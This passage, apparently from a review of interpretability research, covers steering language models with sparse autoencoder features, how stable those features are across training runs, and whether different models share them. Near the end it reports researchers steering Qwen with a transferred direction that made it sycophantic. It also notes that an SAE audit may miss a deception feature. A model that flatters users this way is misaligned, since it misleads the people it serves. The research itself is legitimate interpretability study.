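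Each AxBench concept has only one feature, so filtering out a feature also removes its concept. The filtered average covers only concepts whose features affect the output, while the scores for prompting and LoRA cover all of them. Filtering is a fair way to find features that are useful for steering, but the filtered average doesn't show that SAEs can steer towards any concept a user might choose.

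Steering can also use several features at once. If a broad concept has split into several narrow features, steering with one may capture only part of it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features that correlate best with a behaviour does not give the best steering. Features whose directions are close to a probe for that behaviour often steered about as well as the top-ranked ones.

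### Concepts from forum tags

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published another reply, *Steering LLMs?*, whose title includes the claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". They replaced the automated labels with the tags that people attach to their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum.

They matched features to tags in four steps:

1. For each post, calculate the share of tokens on which a feature fires. If this exceeds a threshold, the feature predicts the tag.
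2. Score each pair of feature and tag with a version of F1 that treats every tag as if it applied to one post in a thousand. This penalises false alarms heavily.
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs for each forum.

They then clamped these features in two layers of Gemma 2 9B and scored the answers as in AxBench. On several forums the average came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, about 0.6 for this model, but prompting still did better.

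The table shows what changed over the course of the dispute.

| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Automated labels | Automated labels | Tags written by people |
| Features | A sample of labelled features | Those with a strong effect on the output | The best matches for each forum |
| Instructions per concept | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| SAE score on Gemma 2 9B | 0.14 to 0.19 | 0.47 to 0.55 | Near 0.6 on several forums |

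The choice of features seems to matter a lot. When Jørgensen and Hansen went back to the automated labels, their selected features still steered better than random ones. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, as did using SAEs with more active features. So carefully matching features to human tags seems to find many that affect the output, even without testing for that effect.

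Jørgensen and Hansen also say that they tuned the strength separately for each feature, while AxBench used one strength for all. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for every concept in AxBench, so this probably doesn't explain the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more instructions to choose each strength, which makes the choice less noisy.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts and not on the forum tags. Prompting scored higher on the forum tags than on AxBench's concepts, possibly because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have too. The researchers also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different set of SAEs. Together, the three studies suggest that a randomly chosen labelled feature usually steers poorly, but a carefully selected one can work fairly well. None found that SAE features steer better than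 prompting.

Prompting is a hard baseline to beat in a model trained to follow instructions, and SAE edits have other uses, such as testing what a feature does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied a much narrower kind of edit. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". They tried to change one fact in the model's activations, such as which name should come last, without changing the others. For comparison, they built supervised directions from the average activations for each name and each word order. Some SAEs trained on these sentences allowed edits about as good as those made with the supervised directions. SAE features can therefore give precise control in at least one well-understood task, when the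 SAE's training data matches the task.

### Why labels can mispredict effects

A label based on activating text describes what the encoder detects, but SAE training does not require the decoder to promote the same tokens. The decoder only has to help reconstruct the activations on which the feature fires. On the word "primary", for example, those activations also contain information about which words may follow.

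In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for features whose decoder directions clearly promote a group of related tokens, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". By their criteria, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 did so. Ablating such a feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with only 0.02 to 0.13 for otherwise similar features without a clear group of tokens. The decoder weights predicted the effect of ablating features with a clear group, but many other features may have no simple effect to predict.

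Detection and steering also differ in timing. Suppose we want a feature that makes a model write "she" instead of "he". The activations on "she" and "he" are easy to tell apart, but by then the model has already produced the word. Steering has to act on earlier tokens, where the activations may look quite different.

*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compares two ways to build a direction for a known concept, using 15 tasks and ten language models. One averages the difference between activations on two possible words. The other averages gradients, which measure how a small change in the activations would affect the probability of each word. The activation method was best at detecting the concept, while the gradient method was about twice as effective for steering.

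SAE features had the weakest steering effect of all the methods tested. On average, they changed the probability of the intended word by 0.050, or 0.075 when the researchers selected features from activations just before the word. But the researchers had chosen features by how well they detected the concept, which AxBench and Arad's team had already found to be a poor predictor of how well a feature steers. They also limited steering strength so that an average loss of 3 per token, for example, could rise to no more than about 3.04. A feature that works only at high strength would look almost useless in this test, although it might do well in AxBench.

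A label that correctly predicts the effect of steering at one strength may not do so at another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered small models over a range of strengths. One feature in Qwen3 1.7B fired on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model questions about itself and counted the answers that contained such a disclaimer.

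| Amount added along the feature's direction | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Adding more of the feature removed the disclaimers, which should not have happened if the label described the feature's effect. At +500 the model instead wrote in a contemplative style about pondering and introspection. But most of these answers were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 met the researchers' standard for intact text, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

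Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner example. Subtracting 200 units of a similar feature reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers, and every answer now spoke as "we", compared with 6% before. Of these answers, 89% were intact. (Subtracting this much is not ablation, because it pushes the activations beyond the point where the feature is off.)

It is unclear how common such switches are. Another Qwen feature behaved much like a dial, and its topic appeared more often as the strength rose from −1,000 to +500. The researchers then screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features and found no other switch that left the text coherent. But Qwen's text was usually already becoming incoherent at strengths high enough to change its style, so the screen could easily have missed some switches.

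### Side effects

Steering can damage the rest of an answer even when it produces the intended concept. In AxBench, stronger steering consistently made answers follow instructions less well, whatever the method. In the earlier layers, the concept also appeared less often once steering passed a certain strength.

Jørgensen and Hansen give examples of steering that damaged Gemma's answers to different degrees. When they raised an "alcohol" feature, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added advice to drink responsibly. When they raised a "China" feature, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. When they raised a "Formula 1" feature, it filled the lyrics of a Rick Astley song with starting grids and pole positions. The researchers call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for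 products.

The automated judge doesn't always measure this damage well. One answer suggested dinosaur-themed names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school, and the judge gave it full marks for following the instruction. When a "Spain" feature made the model write part of its answer in Spanish, the judge gave it no credit for including the concept. Scores averaged over many answers are still useful, but small differences between methods may not mean much.

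Steering can also have side effects on tasks unrelated to the feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked their models for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre. In Llama 3.1 8B, raising a feature for talk about AI and science put related words into 50% to 80% of these answers, though most of the text remained varied and intact.

When researchers subtracted three features at once in Qwen (philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder), some answers kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. Subtracting any one of the three by the same amount did not disrupt these tasks, although the combined change was also almost twice as large as each single change.

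To check whether any change of this size would have the same effect, they tried 50 random directions that distorted the activations about as much. Codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 answers with the random directions and in 7 of 72 with the three features. Five other sets of three features, matched for size, produced no codes in 360 answers but often damaged the text in other ways. So the size of an edit doesn't determine what kind of damage it does.

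Common fluency checks can miss much of this. They look for very short answers and for words repeated many times in a row, so they don't catch answers that keep repeating the same phrases. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added 500 units of all three Qwen features, such a check flagged none of the answers, even though the variety of words had fallen to about a third of its normal level and every answer was heavily repetitive.

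## Whether repeated training finds the same features

An SAE starts training from random weights. If its features are real parts of the network under study, a second SAE trained on the same activations from different random weights should learn them too. A feature's tendency to reappear across such runs is called its seed stability, after the "seed" number that fixes a program's random choices.

Repeated training may not find the same features, because the loss has many local minima and the random initialization affects which one training reaches. Early results were still encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its SAEs were robust to the seed, although it compared only two seeds. According to Paulo and Belrose, early studies found that more than 90% of features reappeared in GPT-2, but those SAEs were fairly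 small and did not use TopK.

### Matching features between runs

The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Before comparing runs, researchers have to match their features, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in the first SAE with the most similar feature in the second, even if several features end up with the same partner. One-to-one matching uses each partner only once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose the first SAE has two features for dogs, and both have a similarity of 0.8 to the second SAE's only dog feature. Nearest-neighbour matching counts both as recurring, while one-to-one matching counts only one. In practice the choice matters little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov,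 Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tried both methods and found that the two sets of matched features overlapped by about 98%.

A pair of features usually counts as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7. Chance matches at this level are very unlikely. When Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one dictionary at random in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, no feature still had a partner above 0.7. But a mixture of two features can still pass this threshold.

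Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule. They matched features one-to-one twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings chose the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7, so it had to detect roughly the same thing as its partner and add roughly the same direction.

### How many features come back

Two SAEs with 32,768 features each were trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. By this rule, they shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%.

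Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Gerasimov's team measured the stability of each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. They matched features by nearest neighbour, comparing only decoder directions. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs.

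They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. If every feature had the same 75% chance of reappearing, almost none would fall into either group, so some features are much more reproducible than others. But the remaining 38% fell in between, so features don't divide cleanly into two kinds.

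### SAE type, sparsity and dictionary size

The table shows results from Gerasimov and colleagues for several SAEs with 16,384 features on the same GPT-2 layer.

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
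| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The L1 SAE was the most stable but reconstructed the activations worst. Among the TopK SAEs, allowing more active features improved reconstruction and reduced stability. Paulo and Belrose found the same two patterns.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite ranking. On Pythia 160M, matched features in their TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.80, higher than in their L1 SAEs. The L1 SAEs had more features that rarely fired, and these matched poorly. They had also chosen the settings that made each type as stable as possible. Which type is more stable in general is therefore unclear.

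Evidence on dictionary size is also mixed. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. In the Gemini text-embedding model, Peng and colleagues could match 91.8% of features between runs with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest SAEs also had twice as many active features. But Gerasimov's team found no uniform trend. As the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features rose from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia 160M and fell from 22% to 9% in one layer of GPT-2.

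Larger dictionaries may lose stability because they add features for rarer things. In the Pythia SAEs that Song and colleagues trained, the average similarity between matched features was 0.51 in the rarest group and 0.96 in the most frequent.

### What unstable features do

Unstable features in GPT-2 fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable features made the reconstruction only slightly worse and changed the model's next-token predictions only modestly. Removing the stable features had a much larger effect on both.

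Stable and unstable features also differ in what they represent. Typical labels for unstable features include "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while labels for stable ones include the phrase "no longer" and similar negations. Among features with good labels, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of labels for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 correctly identified a feature's group from its label alone in 88 of 100 cases, compared with the 50 expected from guessing.

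Checking whether features recur across training seeds can reveal a problem that automated interpretation misses. In an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but many features still had high interpretation scores, as they did in the random networks that Heap's team studied.

A stable feature is not necessarily an underlying feature. Absorption lowers the loss from any random start, so the same gap in a general feature could appear in every run. An SAE can also recover the underlying features well but give different results across runs. In one synthetic test, Song's team gave an SAE 160 features to represent 80 true ones. The true features had close matches in the dictionary, with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The researchers attribute this to the spare capacity, which leaves several equally good choices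 for each true feature.

On the whole, agreement between runs is still informative. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained seven kinds of dictionary on artificial activations under 16 conditions. Runs that agreed more with each other also tended to recover the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90.

### How a subspace can recur without its features

A subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a plane within a three-dimensional space. Many different sets of directions span the same plane, so two SAEs can learn features that span the same plane without having any of those features in common.

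The earlier example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, shows how this can happen. One SAE might learn directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might learn directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can produce any point in the plane using at most two active features. But each direction in one set is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no features match at the 0.7 threshold. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, both sets have the same loss, and only the random start determines which one an SAE learns. If the activations cluster along three particular directions, those directions give a lower loss, and every run should learn them.

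Gerasimov's team found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of one SAE lay mostly in a subspace that also captured the unstable features of other SAEs well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run did almost as well on another run.

These subspaces are large, with an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions fills) of about 450 to 500 out of 768. The same number of stable features had an effective rank of about 620. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture about 59% of an average direction's squared length, so part of the overlap between runs is expected by chance.

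The researchers also built a toy model in 32 dimensions, with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Across training runs, the SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The learned directions for those 20 still overlapped between runs more than expected by chance. Sharing a small subspace is enough to make features unstable, but the researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a language model.

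### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues asked whether measurements from a single run could identify them. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia 70M, using three random starts for each sparsity level, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs.

| k | Features that fired regularly | Stable, share of all features |
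|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Most features at k = 256 were dead, but that only partly explains the drop, because just 16% of the live ones were stable. A theorem that Song's team adapted from earlier work suggests another reason. Two TopK SAEs must have the same features if both perfectly reconstruct sufficiently varied data and no two different combinations of k features produce the same vector. The second condition requires any 2k feature directions to be linearly independent, meaning none is a combination of the others. The layer has 512 dimensions and so at most 512 independent directions, which makes k = 256 the largest value that can meet this requirement.

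Lim's team then trained a classifier on six measurements of each feature, including how often and how strongly it fires. The best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. At k = 64, crowding ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency and 87% for all six measurements together.

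Features in more crowded regions were more stable across training runs. The researchers had expected the opposite, since every run should have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region leaves room for different choices. Matched features also fired on the same tokens, which suggests that they weren't matched by accident just because other directions were nearby. Their median activation correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions.

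This finding is hard to reconcile with the toy model of Gerasimov's team, in which 20 features share a plane. Some of those features must be close neighbours, yet the features in the plane are the unstable ones. Both findings could hold in a real network, because features can share a subspace without being crowded, as the three directions 120 degrees apart do. Lim's team suggests that crowded regions represent important concepts, for which every run produces many features.

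The classifier, trained on Pythia 70M, also worked on larger models. It scored 0.82 on Pythia 410M, where a classifier trained on that model's own features scored 0.83. On GPT-2 small it scored 0.77, compared with 0.82 for a classifier trained on GPT-2 small's own features, but only after the researchers rescaled the measurements to suit GPT-2. Without rescaling, it did worse than guessing. It also transferred poorly from an early stage of SAE training to a late one.

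### More training data

Longer training makes features more stable, up to a point. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data instead of the seed. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to compare SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of features that matched in Gemma 2 2B.

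| SAE type | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| L1 penalty | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

The SAEs trained on 25 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those trained on 500 million, but most of their features did not match. Someone who stops training when reconstruction stops improving may therefore stop long before the features settle.

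These runs probably also shared a random start. In two of the study's three example pairs, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starts were different. Match rates between runs with different starts could be even lower. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features of two SAEs become more similar with more data if the loss has a single best set of features and training gets close to it. Neither condition is known to hold for a real language model.

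### Why the headline rates differ

| Study | Network and dictionary size | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Strict match in one other run | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Decoder match, average over 95 other runs | 75% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Decoder match in at least 95% of runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 8,192 | Decoder match in both other runs | 64% |
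| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, 16,384 | Average similarity of matched pairs | 0.80 |

The two GPT-2 figures describe the same SAEs, so the definition alone can change the result by more than 20 percentage points. An average similarity isn't a share of features. If 80% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.2, the average would also be 0.80. The strict rule lowers the figure further because it also requires the encoder weights to agree.

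Different definitions of a matching feature do not fully explain why stability figures vary. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained TopK SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 70M as Lim's team. Fewer than 2% of features passed the strict rule, and fewer than 10% matched by decoder direction alone. Their dictionaries were twice as large as those of Lim's team and they used a different training recipe, but nobody has tested which difference matters. A stability figure is therefore hard to interpret without the matching rule and the training details. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction loss.

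### Making dictionaries more reproducible

One way to make features more consistent across runs is to change the training. Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights, which raised the strictly shared portion of live features to about 35%. The penalty also left only about 1,700 of 16,384 features alive at k = 40. An ordinary SAE of that size might be just as stable, but they did not train one for comparison. Among features with a valid label, steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. *Aligned Training* (2026) instead ties each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction, to leave training fewer ways to reach different solutions.

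Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best sparse combination on each input, the kind of method that Bricken's team had considered and rejected. Across two small language models and two image models, the average similarity between runs rose to 0.84, which was 18% above the average of six standard designs but only 2% above the best. The full method also penalizes near-duplicate features. Without this penalty, the score on Pythia 160M was slightly higher, but about a quarter of the dictionary consisted of duplicates, so a dictionary can score well on stability while being less varied.

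Another approach is to pool several runs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, averaged the reconstructions of SAEs with different random starts. This is equivalent to putting all their features into one large dictionary and dividing the feature activations by the number of SAEs. The pooled dictionaries reconstructed model activations better than a single SAE with the same total number of features, and also helped with detecting concepts. But the pool contains several copies of each stable feature.

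Gerasimov's team removed these copies, kept the 16,384 features that had recurred most often, and briefly trained a new SAE built from them. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and explained almost as much variance. Its average interpretation score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, but its scores on two editing tests got slightly worse. During the brief training, some of the chosen features drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests these directions help with reconstruction.

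### Using an unstable feature

A feature that appears in only one run can still have a clear label. One of Paulo and Belrose's Pythia features fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer, often non-English words.

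Someone who needs a detector for such citations can use this feature even if another run would not find it, because a saved SAE does not change. Its usefulness depends on how well it works on labelled examples. Choi's team found that dictionaries with quite different stability were often about equally good at detecting known concepts with one or a few features. An unstable feature can also suggest a hypothesis to test by other means, or be used for steering if its effects hold up in tests.

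Finding a feature in one SAE is weak evidence that the network itself treats the concept as a separate unit, since another SAE may divide the same subspace differently. An explanation of the network's behaviour that depends on the feature should be checked in other runs. The absence of a feature is also weak evidence. A third of features appear in only one of nine SAEs, so if a safety audit finds no feature for deception in one SAE, that doesn't show that the model does not represent deception.

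## Whether different language models share features

Even two SAEs trained on the same network learn partly different features, so nobody should expect a perfect match between SAEs trained on different networks. Researchers have also meant three different things by universality in language models:

- A feature in one model has a counterpart in another model that fires on the same text.
- Matched features have a similar arrangement in the two activation spaces, so features that are close together in one are also close together in the other.
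- One dictionary can serve several models at once.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Two models could have matching features in completely different arrangements, for example.

### Two versions of one small model

Bricken and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer twice from different random starts and trained an SAE on each version. They ran both versions on the same text and measured activation correlation, which is how closely two features' activations rise and fall together across tokens. For each feature in one SAE, they took its highest correlation with any feature in the other. The median of these values was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons the same way.

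A low correlation can mean that the models represent different things or that the two SAEs split the same concept differently. This comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

Features that fire together might still affect the output differently. In a one-layer model, each feature has a fixed output weight for every token in the vocabulary, which sets how much the feature raises or lowers that token's score. The activations of the two Arabic-script features had a correlation of 0.91, but their output weights had a correlation of only 0.23.

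Most of this gap comes from tokens that the features barely affect. Suppose two features give a weight of 3 to the same 150 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000, and small random weights with a standard deviation of 0.3 to all the others. Their output weights would have a correlation of only about 0.23, although the features agree on every token they strongly promote. In the most extreme case, two features fired on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their output weights were negatively correlated. The only token that both strongly promoted was the full stop that follows "pone" in citations.

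Bricken's team multiplied each feature's activation by its output weight for the token that came next, which removes most of the irrelevant weights. Features with similar activations usually scored similarly on this measure too, so they helped predict the same tokens. But the two models had the same architecture and training data, so the comparison tested only what the team calls the most minimal version of universality.

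### A transformer and a Mamba model

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia 160M, a transformer that can access earlier tokens directly, with Mamba 130M, which instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at every token. They trained SAEs with 24,576 features on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24, then used a million tokens to look for the Mamba feature that best matched each Pythia feature. They also matched Pythia's features with features from new SAEs on the same model and from SAEs on a second Pythia trained from another random start.

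| Where the matches came from | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another random start | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Retraining the SAEs alone accounts for most of the shortfall from 1, and changing the architecture adds very little. Matching features tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature from layer 4 of Pythia usually matched one near layer 8 of Mamba. Neurons in the two models showed almost no similarity.

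However, the highest correlations are the least informative. Wang and colleagues found that correlations close to 1 came mostly from features for individual tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Two such features match perfectly if both fire on every instance of the token, even if the models use the token differently. Features with more complex meanings usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

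Each Pythia feature also had about 590,000 possible partners, which makes chance matches more likely for rare features. If a Pythia feature fires on only one token in the sample, any Mamba feature that fires only on that token has a correlation of 1 with it. The near-zero result for neurons doesn't rule out such chance matches, because neurons are active on far more of the text.

### Comparing the arrangement of features

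Researchers can't compare decoder directions from two models by cosine similarity, because the axes of the two activation spaces have no common meaning. The spaces may not even have the same number of dimensions. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the relationships among features instead:

1. Run the same text through both models and pair each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other that has the highest activation correlation.
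2. Remove pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose five top tokens have no word in common, and pairs that share a partner with another pair.
3. List the decoder directions of the remaining features in two tables, so that each row of one table corresponds to the same row of the other.
4. Calculate how similar the tables are, then repeat the calculation with random pairings.

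They used two measures of similarity. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each table to its main directions of variation. It then finds weighted sums of the columns in one table that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the columns in the other, and averages these correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the distance between every pair of features within each model, then compares the order of these distances between the models.

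SVCCA is less strict than RSA because it ignores stretching as well as rotation. Suppose four features lie at the corners of a rectangle that is 1 unit wide and 2 units tall in one model, and 4 units wide and 2 units tall in another. The SVCCA score is a perfect 1, because widening the first rectangle produces the second. But each feature's nearest neighbour changes from the one beside it to the one above or below it, so the RSA score is only 0.5.

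Real models show a similar gap. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, and RSA was 0.195, compared with about 0.0004. Both scores are far above chance, but the RSA score means that distances between features in one model only weakly predict distances in the other. The evidence that the models arrange their features similarly is therefore much stronger if stretching doesn't count as a difference. In most of Lan and colleagues' comparisons, middle layers were the most similar.

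Some groups of related features were also similar across models. For 24 emotion features in Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M, SVCCA was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings. For 21 country features in two Gemma models, SVCCA was 0.39, compared with 0.17 for random pairings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chance scores are higher in small groups because a few points are easier to fit.

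### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE that learns from two or more models at once. It has a separate encoder and decoder for each model but a single list of feature activations. With models A and B, feature i therefore has two decoder directions, d_i^A and d_i^B. The relative length of these directions is a common measure of how much each model uses the feature:

R_i = ‖d_i^A‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

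A value near 0.5 suggests that both models use the feature, while a value near 1 or 0 suggests that only one does.

Researchers mainly use crosscoders to find differences between models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explain that the training favours shared features, because a shared feature can reduce the reconstruction error for both models while taking up only one of the limited number of active features. In artificial data with known concepts, the crosscoders learned shared concepts before those that belonged to only one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, this version found a Llama feature for American exceptionalism and several Qwen features for pro-China narratives. The standard crosscoder found only one broad feature of this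 kind.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) suggests that the standard crosscoder method overestimates how much two models share when their activations differ a lot. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found the opposite error when comparing Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. With an L1 penalty, the crosscoder could class a feature as exclusive to the chat model even though it was present in the original model's activations. The number of shared features in a crosscoder is therefore weak evidence of how much the models have in common.

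A better test is to use the crosscoder to transfer a direction it did not learn. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder. They identified the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged the matching Qwen directions. Steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic in much the same way. No single feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original direction, so the crosscoder had not simply learned a sycophancy feature.

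### One dictionary for four models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (September 2026) trained a single dictionary for four models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The models come from different developers and split text into tokens differently. For example, one might treat "1989" as a single token and another might split it into "198" and "9". The method therefore divides the text into short stretches that end where a token ends in all four models, and uses each model's activations on the last token of each stretch.

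Every model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, say, must stand for the same thing in all of them. Training encourages this in two ways:

- All four models select the same 128 features, out of 32,768, for each stretch of text. The method rescales each model's feature activations to the same overall size, adds them up and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals. Half of the time, one randomly chosen model makes the selection alone, so that the dictionary also works with a single model.
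- Each decoder has to reconstruct its own model's activations both from that model's feature activations and from those of every other model.

If E(m, n) is the relative squared error when the feature activations of model m reconstruct model n, the main part of the loss for N models is

L = (1/N) Σ_m E(m, m) + (1/(N(N − 1))) Σ_{m ≠ n} E(m, n)

The rescaling is essential because typical activation size differs by a factor of about 1,000 between models. Without it, Gemma contributed 93% of the total and largely determined which features were active.

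The table compares four separate SAEs with SharedSAE when each model selects its features alone. Prediction quality is 1 if replacing the activations with their reconstruction doesn't worsen the model's predictions, and 0 if the reconstruction does no better than the average activation. For the separate SAEs, the correlation is between each feature and its best match in another model.

| | Separate SAEs | SharedSAE |
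|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.831 | 0.803 |
| Prediction quality | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| Median correlation between models | 0.428 | 0.785 |

SharedSAE keeps 96.6% of the explained variance, and its correlations are 1.8 times as high. On an average token, all four models shared 59 of 128 features, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

The shared features agree less in their effects. For a sample of features, Ognev and colleagues listed the 30 tokens that each feature promoted most in each model. The median overlap between models was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. This measure underestimates the agreement because it doesn't count translations. For example, a feature for geological layers promoted English words in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen. When they steered with 12 labelled features, several topic features worked in most or all of the models,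 but features for particular tokens, such as month names, never did. So even when a feature's label also fits in another model, steering with the feature may not work there.

### Adding a new model

If a dictionary can accept new models, researchers could label its features once and reuse the labels. To add a model to SharedSAE, Ognev's team froze everything they had already trained and trained only an encoder and decoder for the new model. They tested this by leaving out each of the four models in turn, training on the other three and then adding the missing one. On average, SharedSAE explained 98% as much of the variance in the added model as that model's own separate SAE did.

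The method also worked for Qwen3.5 2B, in which three quarters of the layers use a different kind of attention. The shared dictionary explained 97% as much variance as a separate SAE did. It did about as well as a separate SAE for a chat-trained Llama and for Hunyuan 1.8B, a model from another developer.

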